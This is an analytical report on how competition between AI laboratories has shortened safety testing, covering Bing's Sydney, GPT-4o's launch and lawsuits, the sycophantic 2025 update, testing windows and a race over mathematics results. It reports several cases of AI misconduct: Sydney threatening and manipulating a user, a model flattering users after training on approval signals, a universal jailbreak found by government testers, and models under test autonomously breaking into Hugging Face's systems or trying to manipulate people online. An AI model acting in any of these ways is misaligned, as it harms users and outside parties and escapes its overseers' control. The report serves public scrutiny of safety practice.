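Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such conversations were part of the learning process and would be "impossible to discover in the lab". OpenAI calls its broader version of this argument iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) describes this as releasing systems, learning from how people use them and then refining the safety measures. Its supporters would add that it is better to find faults while models are weak than all at once in a strong one.

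A calculation with invented numbers shows why the argument appeals to engineers. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000. If testers hold 1,000 conversations, the chance that they see it at least once is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10 per cent. If 100,000 members of the public hold one conversation each, about ten of them will see it. Users also try things that testers might not think of, such as arguing with a search engine about the date.

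Bing's record supports part of this. Microsoft learned within ten days that long conversations went wrong, and a crude limit on their length fixed most of the trouble. Fewer people were affected because Microsoft had given access gradually, and it could change the product immediately because it ran on Microsoft's own servers.

But Scott's word "impossible" is hard to defend. Roose needed one evening and no special equipment. Microsoft could have paid fifty people to chat with Sydney for two hours each, and some of them would probably have become bored or rude enough to provoke the same behavior. This is uncertain because people published only the strangest of a very large number of chats, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how common those were. The complaint from November is better evidence that the problem could be found before launch, since it came from a much smaller test. A company learns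 from releasing a model early only if someone reads the complaints, and Microsoft either failed to notice this one or did not think it important.

The argument also supports some kind of release, but not a particular size or date. Microsoft could have learned about long conversations from a few thousand volunteers in January, limiting the length of chats at first and raising the limit as it gained confidence. That would have drawn less attention and delayed the public response Nadella wanted from Google.

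### Harm and embarrassment

Most of what went wrong in these weeks was merely embarrassing. Bard's mistake about a telescope harmed nobody, and Alphabet's shares recovered within months. Bing could search and write but could not carry out its threats, and there is no documented case of anyone hurting themselves or another person because of what it wrote. Roose said his conversation left him unsettled and unable to sleep. A more vulnerable person might have reacted worse to two hours of manipulation, and Microsoft took that risk, though nobody has shown that it led to an injury.

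ChatGPT made some extra work for people who had not chosen to use it. On 5 December 2022 Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily banned answers written with the chatbot. Users were posting thousands of them, many plausible but wrong, and volunteers had to read each one carefully to tell whether it was correct.

The damage to safety procedures was more serious. Microsoft ran GPT-4 in India without the review it had agreed on with OpenAI, and OpenAI's directors could not supervise a launch because they had not heard about it. Less than two months after ChatGPT appeared, Google had a plan to speed up its reviews. If the unnamed sources are right, Altman had hurried to release ChatGPT because of a chatbot that Anthropic was holding back.

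## GPT-4o and the time given to safety testing since 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o in a live webcast on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, I/O. The model handled text, pictures and speech, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, showed it translating and answering aloud. Rushing to release ChatGPT had probably added little risk because the underlying technology was already familiar. GPT-4o, however, was new, and OpenAI's staff had to test it before a date the company's leaders had already chosen.

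### Nine days in May

*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) gives the fullest account of how the company chose GPT-4o's launch date. Its sources, all anonymous, said OpenAI knew that Google would present new AI features on 14 May and wanted to draw attention away from them. The safety teams had nine days for testing and worked more than 20 hours on some of those days. They begged Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but she told them this date could not change. OpenAI denies that Google influenced the date and says only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

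A July 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, focuses on the tests of whether GPT-4o could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI had recently adopted rules for such tests, called the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply them. Three people said that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests, which took one week. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

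In the same investigation, a member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to finish the tests. His team had rehearsed for weeks beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April he and Murati had also agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already checked. A spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

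Both sides therefore agree that the schedule was tight but disagree about whether it mattered. The fallback counts in OpenAI's favour, because it meant a bad result could still change what the company launched on the day. But someone had to interpret the result first, and the team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the scores, that it would have little time to do so.

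According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI had not finished or verified all the tests by 13 May, and the safety team's verdict that the model was safe was preliminary. A researcher later told others inside the company that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's minds or get them to do things. OpenAI had promised not to release a model with a high rating. The company replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that "medium" was correct. In its system card, published on 8 August, OpenAI placed the model's written persuasion just above the line between low and medium. Outsiders cannot tell who was right, but even on OpenAI's account, its researchers were still disagreeing about how to measure persuasion after millions of people had started using the model.

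OpenAI did hold back the lifelike voice, the most striking part of the webcast, while it did more safety work. A small group of paying users first received it at the end of July. OpenAI only needed to show the voice in May, not release it, to take attention from Google.

Kahn and colleagues report a similar dispute over o1, a model that works through problems step by step. OpenAI released it in preview on 12 September 2024. Many staff thought it was not ready, and the team that refines a model's answers was still working on it after the release. One source said Altman pushed for speed largely because he wanted to prove to investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Two members of the board's safety committee responded that the company had evaluated o1 rigorously and delivered it safely.

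### The lawsuits

Since August 2025, a growing number of families have sued OpenAI over deaths they connect with GPT-4o, and several blame the rushed launch. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, accuses the company and Altman of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI and Altman had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race.

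Other plaintiffs make the same connection. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group involved in many of the cases, says that OpenAI bypassed meaningful safety testing of the model that Joshua Enneking used before his death at 26. Another suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. According to Fortune (2025), the complaint alleges that Soelberg was already unstable and encountered ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment", after the launch of GPT-4o, and that OpenAI had squeezed months of testing into a week to beat Google by a day.

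OpenAI answered the Raine family in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. The company had already acknowledged in August that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

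California has since consolidated the state cases in one San Francisco court. There were 12 in June 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a judge refused to dismiss or pause a parallel federal case over the Connecticut deaths. That ruling concerned the overlap between the state and federal proceedings, not whether OpenAI was at fault.

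Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states cite insufficient testing between releases as part of their evidence. Their case may be easier to prove than the families' cases, because they can show deception without showing that a shorter test caused a particular death.

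The families' argument about the schedule holds only if more time would have revealed the fault and OpenAI would have acted on it. The tests that the newspapers described looked for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and another month of them would probably have revealed little about how the model treats a distressed teenager over several months of conversation. OpenAI also made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so the version that Adam Raine was using in spring 2025 was not the one that staff had tested in those nine days.

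The plaintiffs have better evidence that the company neglected a danger it knew about. For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. One of them, Gretchen Krueger, had tested an earlier OpenAI model around 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance when asked about suicide and eating disorders. Some of the harm to users, she said, "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". If so, the company had about four years to develop a test for this danger, and the rush in May 2024 explains only a small part of the failure.

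### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed explanation of the update. Late in training, a model writes answers, software scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

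Before launch, the GPT-4o update passed the automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model to judge how it behaves, said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results. It launched the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

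The warning sounds more specific in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a discussion channel about that problem. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review, but then the review missed what the company's own specialists were talking about. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

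OpenAI does not mention competitors in its explanation, though a company might well leave them out. The newspaper's account also gives no sign that staff were hurrying to meet a date. The testers had time to notice the fault and report it, but their managers preferred the version that made people more likely to return the next day. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, recalled that when he introduced such usage figures in early 2023, some colleagues could not see why they mattered, because until then success had meant an impressive research demonstration. By 2025 the figures mattered more. The update is therefore better evidence of the influence of a large consumer business than of a wish to be first.

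In October 2025 Turley told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that its newer, safer model was not connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. This came six months after the flattering update and cannot explain it, but it shows how a rival's success could make such a choice more tempting in future.

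Withdrawing the update only partly solved the problem. OpenAI went back to the March version, which Altman also considered too flattering, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### How long testers have had

On 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the newspaper's report that testers had six months with GPT-4, but some now had less than a week with a new model. One of them called this "reckless". A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months.

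The Decoder summarises two further complaints from the newspaper. OpenAI had promised to find out how dangerous someone could make its models by training them further on specialised material, for instance about viruses, but had done this thoroughly only with older models. It also sometimes tested checkpoints, which are unfinished versions, and then released a later version. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient.

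Within days METR, an outside non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, confirmed part of the report. It had helped OpenAI evaluate o3, the successor to o1. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* quotes METR as saying that it had "relatively little time", less than it had for o1, and that longer tests usually reveal more.

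Some laboratories also released models before publishing their safety documents. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, describing the first version as experimental, and published a short model card three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card six weeks later. A laboratory that publishes late may still have run the tests, but outsiders cannot check while people are already using the model. Google and OpenAI both relied on how they classified their models, although the public can do the same things with an "experimental" model as with a finished one. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

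Outside testers were still short of time in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it in April. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards for any request. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own testers had confirmed the fix. The institute could not verify the final version before the release, though lack of time may not have been the reason.

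In July 2026 several testers told Axios that they were getting days to test a model, where they used to get weeks. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they can't use all the time they are given. Companies give access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may be reluctant to complain about it, so public complaints probably understate the problem.

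| Model | Released | Testing window | Source for the window | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Six months | City AM | Same day |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Seven to nine days | Sun Journal; Kahn and colleagues | 8 August 2024 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | No figure; some staff thought it was not ready | Kahn and colleagues | Same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | No figure | None | 16 April 2025 |
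| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No figure | None | None |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | "Relatively little time" for METR | TechTwisted | Same day |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | No figure | None | 20 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No figure; no outside check of the final safeguards | Transformer | April 2026 |
| Several, not named | Mid-2026 | Days instead of weeks for some outside testers | Axios | Not applicable |

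The table is incomplete, and most of it concerns OpenAI, partly because more of its staff have talked to reporters. The testing periods are also not strictly comparable, because the six months for GPT-4 cover all the testing, while METR described only its own share. Bing's users also got GPT-4 early, so not all of those six months came before public use. The figures still support a general decline in testing time between 2023 and 2026, which both insiders and outside testers describe.

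### When a rival releases first

In April 2025, a few days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Under this version, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another laboratory releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

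Other laboratories had similar provisions. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent protection, and said it would then press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the safety protocols it had set out might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

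These clauses are based on the risk a model adds beyond what existing models already pose. If a rival's unprotected model will already help a criminal with a cyberattack, a laboratory that keeps strict safeguards loses customers to that rival without stopping the crime. Its restraint may even leave people worse off if it also loses its influence over the industry.

The argument works best for people who choose a model in order to do harm, since they will look for the one with the weakest safeguards. It does not work for people harmed by a chatbot they are using for something else, because a flattering model from another company does not make ChatGPT any less dangerous to someone confiding in it. Another problem is that the laboratory that wants to release its model decides whether the rival's is comparable. If each laboratory is only slightly more careful than the least careful one, several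 rounds of this could leave all of them much less careful than when they started. OpenAI's promise to announce an adjustment publicly offers some protection, because outsiders could at least see the change and dispute it.

None of these clauses mentions testing time. OpenAI shortened the safety testing of GPT-4o a year before it adopted its clause, and Google's conference did not expose anyone to a dangerous new model that would have justified the hurry.

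Critics of the new framework focused more on what OpenAI had removed. Fortune (2025) reports that the framework no longer lists persuasion, the risk staff had disagreed about after GPT-4o's launch, among the dangers OpenAI tracks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, also complained that OpenAI had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, the specialised versions discussed in the Financial Times report. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, though he was glad the company had updated the document at all. There is no evidence that the dispute over GPT-4o led OpenAI to drop persuasion.

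### Are days a fair measure?

A laboratory can reasonably object that a short testing period does not necessarily mean less testing, since software now does much of the testing. Staff can also prepare before the model is ready, as they did for GPT-4o. GPT-4 was a much larger step than most of the models since, and if a new model differs only slightly from one that millions of people already use, testers can concentrate on the differences.

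The update that made GPT-4o flatter users supports part of this objection, because OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy rather than time. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler argues that OpenAI should have had such a test, and asks what it would have shown. A laboratory could learn more from one day of the right tests than from six months of the wrong ones. The case also counts against the idea that small steps are safe, since OpenAI had considered the update too minor to announce in advance.

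Some safety testing does not get faster with more computers. Evaluators who study whether a model helps beginners with laboratory biology have to wait for participants to do the lab work. Repairs also take time. In a hypothetical case, testers need one day to find a fault, engineers need three to fix it, and the testers need another to check the result. Each repair then takes a working week, so six weeks allow six repairs. Even if testers find a jailbreak in six hours, somebody still has to check whether the repair holds and whether it has created a new fault. Automation shortens the search for faults more than it shortens the rest of the cycle.

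Testers will also miss a small rise in a problem that is already rare. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though many of them might have done so without a chatbot. If a new model raised the share to 0.10 per cent, a company would have to compare about 150,000 users of the new model with the same number using the old one for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It could do that only by releasing the model gradually and monitoring its users.

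Monitoring after release can replace some testing if the company looks for the right things. OpenAI reacted within a weekend when thousands of users complained about flattery, but people in the middle of a delusion seldom complain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how often such conversations occurred. Their newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. The reporting cannot establish how many of them would have fallen ill anyway.

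A short testing period is most worrying when the testers ask for more time and their managers refuse because of a release date. Kahn and colleagues report that this happened with GPT-4o.

### Harm during the tests

More testing is not always safer. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models before release, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Axios, the models did this autonomously. OpenAI promised to strengthen its security and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an incident of its own soon after the break-in, and that the UK AI Security Institute described another, in which an Anthropic model under test had tried to manipulate people online. The institute says that this attempt caused no harm.

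Nobody has shown that a race caused the breach. But the breach weakens an assumption behind the argument over testing windows, that a model can do no harm until its maker releases it. The owners of the systems at Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test, and a longer window would have given the models more opportunity to reach those systems unless OpenAI had also contained the models better. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests.

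Some evaluators therefore want outsiders to begin testing while a laboratory is still training a model. Outside testers would then have more time without delaying the launch, and they might find a dangerous ability before staff gave the model much freedom. But more people would be working with an unfinished model, and somebody would have to secure each person's connection to it. Anthropic called for shared standards for building and securing test environments. Chan thought earlier tests and tighter isolation would help, but he doubted anyone could reliably contain a model much more intelligent than its testers. Iowa has since made OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate count in its lawsuit.

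## Mathematics results, 2025 and 2026: laboratories competing to be first

Mathematics suits a laboratory that wants to show off a model. Some of its problems are famous even among people who cannot follow them, a correct proof stays correct, and the laboratory can announce a proof without letting anybody use the model that found it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were competing over the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Little more than a year later, a rumour about a rival led OpenAI to run thousands of AI agents on the hardest open problems in mathematics.

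### Gold medals in July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets secondary-school students six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave that year's problems to an experimental model, which had to write its proofs in ordinary English within the students' time limit. Each model solved five problems but failed on the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

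Google DeepMind had arranged for the Olympiad's coordinators to mark its model's answers by the criteria they used for the students. OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its model's answers and accepted a score only when all three agreed. The medallists did not have the official marking scheme, and Thang Luong of Google DeepMind pointed out that losing a single point would have lowered the result from gold to silver. OpenAI published the proofs, so anyone could check them.

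OpenAI announced its score on Saturday 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind followed on Monday. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that his company had respected the organisers' request to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had been applauded. Noam Brown of OpenAI said an organiser had asked the company only to wait until the ceremony was over, which it had done. Harmonic, a start-up that had also tried the problems, waited until 28 July, the date it said the organisers had requested. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced before that date, though Google DeepMind said it had received permission.

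OpenAI got most of the attention by going first, but lost some goodwill. The race moved the announcement by a couple of days but did not affect the release. OpenAI said it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months, so going first had no effect on safety.

### Ten Erdős problems with published answers

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which are open. On 17 October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI's science team wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers.

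Weil deleted the post. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had made a similar claim, said he had not meant to mislead anyone and that searching the literature is hard and valuable work, which is true. The claim probably did little damage because the correction came so quickly, but one message to Bloom would have prevented the mistake. Checking the proofs would not have helped, because they were correct but not new.

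### The pace in 2026

Within months AI models were solving problems that really were open. Smithsonian Magazine mentions an OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem, posed by Erdős in 1946, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used AI to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when a map made of polynomials can be reversed. In August OpenAI presented ten results from its model GPT-6 Astra. Earlier in the year, the blogger thezvi had remarked in *AI #162* that Anthropic had so far chosen not to join the "look what our unreleased model can do" contest, though mathematics was also a relative weakness of its models.

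Some mathematicians thought the laboratories' real aim was money. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) quotes Michael Harris of Columbia University, who described "a competition to the death" in which the laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment. Anthropic was moving towards a stock market listing at the time.

Scientists have often made the same discovery independently, and AI can bring such discoveries much closer together in time. On 23 July 2026 Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted a proof about unclonable encryption, a way of storing a message in quantum particles so that an eavesdropper cannot turn it into two readable copies. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a proof of the same result three hours and eighteen minutes later. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that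 neither team knew about the other. Both had heard the problem at a talk in Berkeley that month, and both credited the same AI model with the central idea. Ananth and Sahai used software that helps models to propose and criticise solutions, while Ragavan directed the model in two-hour stretches.

The two teams stayed friendly after the tie. A student who had seen Ragavan's draft and heard about the other proof on the same afternoon put them in touch, and they discussed merging their papers. Neither team had a company's reputation to defend. But if everybody has the same model, hearing a good question may be enough to start a race, and the person who asked it has little protection. Anne Broadbent, who helped found this research area, also worried about graduate students, because she would normally have given them a problem like this one.

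### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a moving fluid. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must continue to do so, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere after a finite time, which they call a singularity or a blow-up. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot do this, so an answer has few practical uses. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

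The official statement has four versions, and proving any one of them settles the problem. Versions A and B state that the motion always stays smooth, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats like wallpaper (B). Versions C and D state that the motion can break down in those two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), and mathematicians often test ideas on them first.

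Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent years on blow-ups with an outside force, a route that few others were taking. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, sketches their idea. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, is one of the best-known living mathematicians. Write the equation as N(u) = f, where u is the flow, f is the force, and N is the rule connecting them. Suppose that a gentle flow u_lo needs the force f_lo. Add a much finer ripple u_hi, so that

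N(u_lo + u_hi) = f_lo + f_hi.

The construction adds a large ripple that needs hardly any extra force, which means that N(u_lo + u_hi) − N(u_lo) must be close to zero. It repeats this step infinitely many times, with a finer ripple each time. If the ripples accumulate quickly enough and the extra forces shrink quickly enough, the flow becomes infinite at a chosen moment while the total force stays smooth.

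Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had done the first half of this for several equations, but the sum of their forces was rough, which the prize problem does not allow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, working with several AI models, found how to keep the force smooth for the Euler equations. OpenAI's agents did the same for the Navier–Stokes equations.

### From 15 August to 8 September

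Buckmaster and Alpöge described their work as a personal collaboration with no formal involvement by their employers. It had gone slowly for most of a year. The table lists their dates beside OpenAI's. Each column relies mainly on that side's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force | – |
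| 22 August | Finish checking the proof in Lean; start making it readable | – |
| 28 August | – | Has a new model in training from this date |
| 1 September | – | Hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have fallen; starts its agents |
| 3 September | Buckmaster tells an OpenAI mathematician that the pair will publish soon | The mathematician asks for details, to avoid competing |
| 4 September | Buckmaster offers to talk the following week | Asks to meet that day |
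| 5 September | – | Agents complete the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster talks to OpenAI twice and rejects its proposals | Completes the check in Lean; offers to coordinate publication |
| 7 September | Publish three results shortly before midnight | – |
| 8 September | – | Publishes in the morning |

The rumour was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem with a smooth force, not a Millennium problem. They believed they had also found a blow-up for an easier variant of Navier–Stokes, but they had not finished checking it in Lean and did not publish it.

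OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave them every open Millennium problem and a few others. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem and found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force, which surprised the staff. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

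Bubeck put the cost of the computing at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's post, calculated that the agents' 300 billion tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) would have cost a customer $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. By either estimate, OpenAI spent more than the $1 million prize, which it said it did not intend to claim.

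### Two accounts of the credit dispute

Buckmaster published his version of events on the night of 7 September, and Bubeck answered on X the next day. Sam Altman supported Bubeck within half an hour. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* sets out the disagreement and notes that no independent party has checked either account of the private calls.

| Question | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
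|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI start? | Information about the pair's progress had reached the company | It had heard public rumours about Anthropic, and its new model had just improved sharply |
| Why did it consider an outside force? | Hardly anyone else was taking that route, so he found the choice suspicious | It gave all four official versions of the problem to separate groups of agents |
| How much did people contribute? | A whole team, although Bubeck had written of "very little human input" | The team had no research-level knowledge of fluids and could not add much to the mathematics |
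| Did Bubeck want Alpöge removed as an author? | Yes, he said so twice | He said it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, and meant only a paper about OpenAI's own proof |
| Did he threaten Buckmaster? | Yes, by asking why he would ruin his career | He was asking why anyone would risk a career over unfounded accusations; he has apologised for his words |

Despite their tone, the two sides agree on several points. Both say that a rumour prompted OpenAI's effort, and OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to the forced Euler result. Both describe a proposal in which Buckmaster would write up OpenAI's proof without Alpöge. Bubeck reasonably objected to making Alpöge, a rival's employee, an author of OpenAI's work. For Buckmaster, however, accepting would have meant putting his name on a famous theorem and leaving out the colleague who had worked towards it with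 him for a year.

OpenAI's published description of the human input fits Buckmaster's account better than it fits Bubeck's first message. OpenAI staff chose the easier problems, moved agents between tasks and passed ideas between groups. Bubeck may still be right that the staff contributed almost no mathematics, since a person can manage a research group without understanding its subject.

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI solved the Euler problem by completely different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to theirs. The similarity may not reflect badly on OpenAI, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed and published the method, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. If both teams started from the same papers, one would expect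 their proofs to be similar.

By Buckmaster's account, he told OpenAI on 3 September, while its agents were still running, that two people had work they would post shortly. He did not say which problem they had solved, so OpenAI could have avoided it only by stopping everything on his word. Naming the problem would have meant trusting a competitor with 10,000 agents not to use the information to publish first.

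### A paper its authors apologised for

Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks making their proofs readable. Buckmaster wrote that the first proof Alpöge sent him, written by a language model, was "the most horrendous I have ever read". When they learned that OpenAI was about to publish, they released what they had. Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster as saying that one of the three papers, on the Euler equations, "can only be described as AI slop. I am sorry for this."

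Competition lowered quality here, much as Hill and Stein found in structural biology, but it harmed the explanation rather than the result. Buckmaster and Alpöge were willing to rush out an ugly write-up of the Euler proof, which Lean had already confirmed on 22 August, but they held back the result that Lean had not finished checking because it might have been false.

It is unclear how much the world gained from OpenAI's speed. Tao thought, based on the results Buckmaster and Alpöge had published, that the remaining step to Navier–Stokes looked feasible in the near future. If he was right, OpenAI brought the solution forward by perhaps weeks or months. Mathematicians benefited little from having it sooner, and they got worse papers.

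### Did the model learn from its customers?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and Buckmaster had paid a large OpenAI bill from his research funds. So they wanted to know whether their work had helped OpenAI, their competitor. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had looked up specific user data. It could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had improved its models, though it considered this unlikely.

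The Euler proof existed by 15 August and the new model was in training from 28 August, so the dates do not rule out that the model was trained on the proof. Buckmaster (2026), in *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, drew attention to the training date by quoting OpenAI's sentence about it as soon as the company published. According to Axios, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and people with personal accounts can opt out. TNW notes that the matter depends on which products and plans the two men used, and whether OpenAI was entitled to train on that data. It also asks whether the company will release the agents' logs.

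Direct copying looks unlikely, because OpenAI's Euler proof dealt with a different version of the problem and used a different method. Training on thousands of such conversations could still have made the model slightly better at this kind of argument, but outsiders would find that almost impossible to prove or disprove. A scientist who fears being scooped may therefore still worry when the tool's supplier is also a competitor.

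### Running an unfinished model because of a rumour

OpenAI began using the new model at large scale four days after it says training started, then replaced it with a further trained version while the agents were still working. The model was probably built from an existing one, since four days is very little time to train a frontier model from scratch, and staff may have known a lot about its predecessor. But OpenAI called the new model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model at the time, so experience with older models was only a partial guide.

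The way OpenAI ran the test looks more like an attempt to win than the evaluation the company describes, although testing an unreleased model on hard problems is a normal way to find out what it can do. OpenAI moved its agents to the problem most likely to be solved, whereas measuring the model's ability across the Millennium problems would have meant leaving agents on all of them. Altman was frank about the motive in a post quoted by TNW, writing that after hearing the rumours about Anthropic, OpenAI was "curious if ours could do it too".

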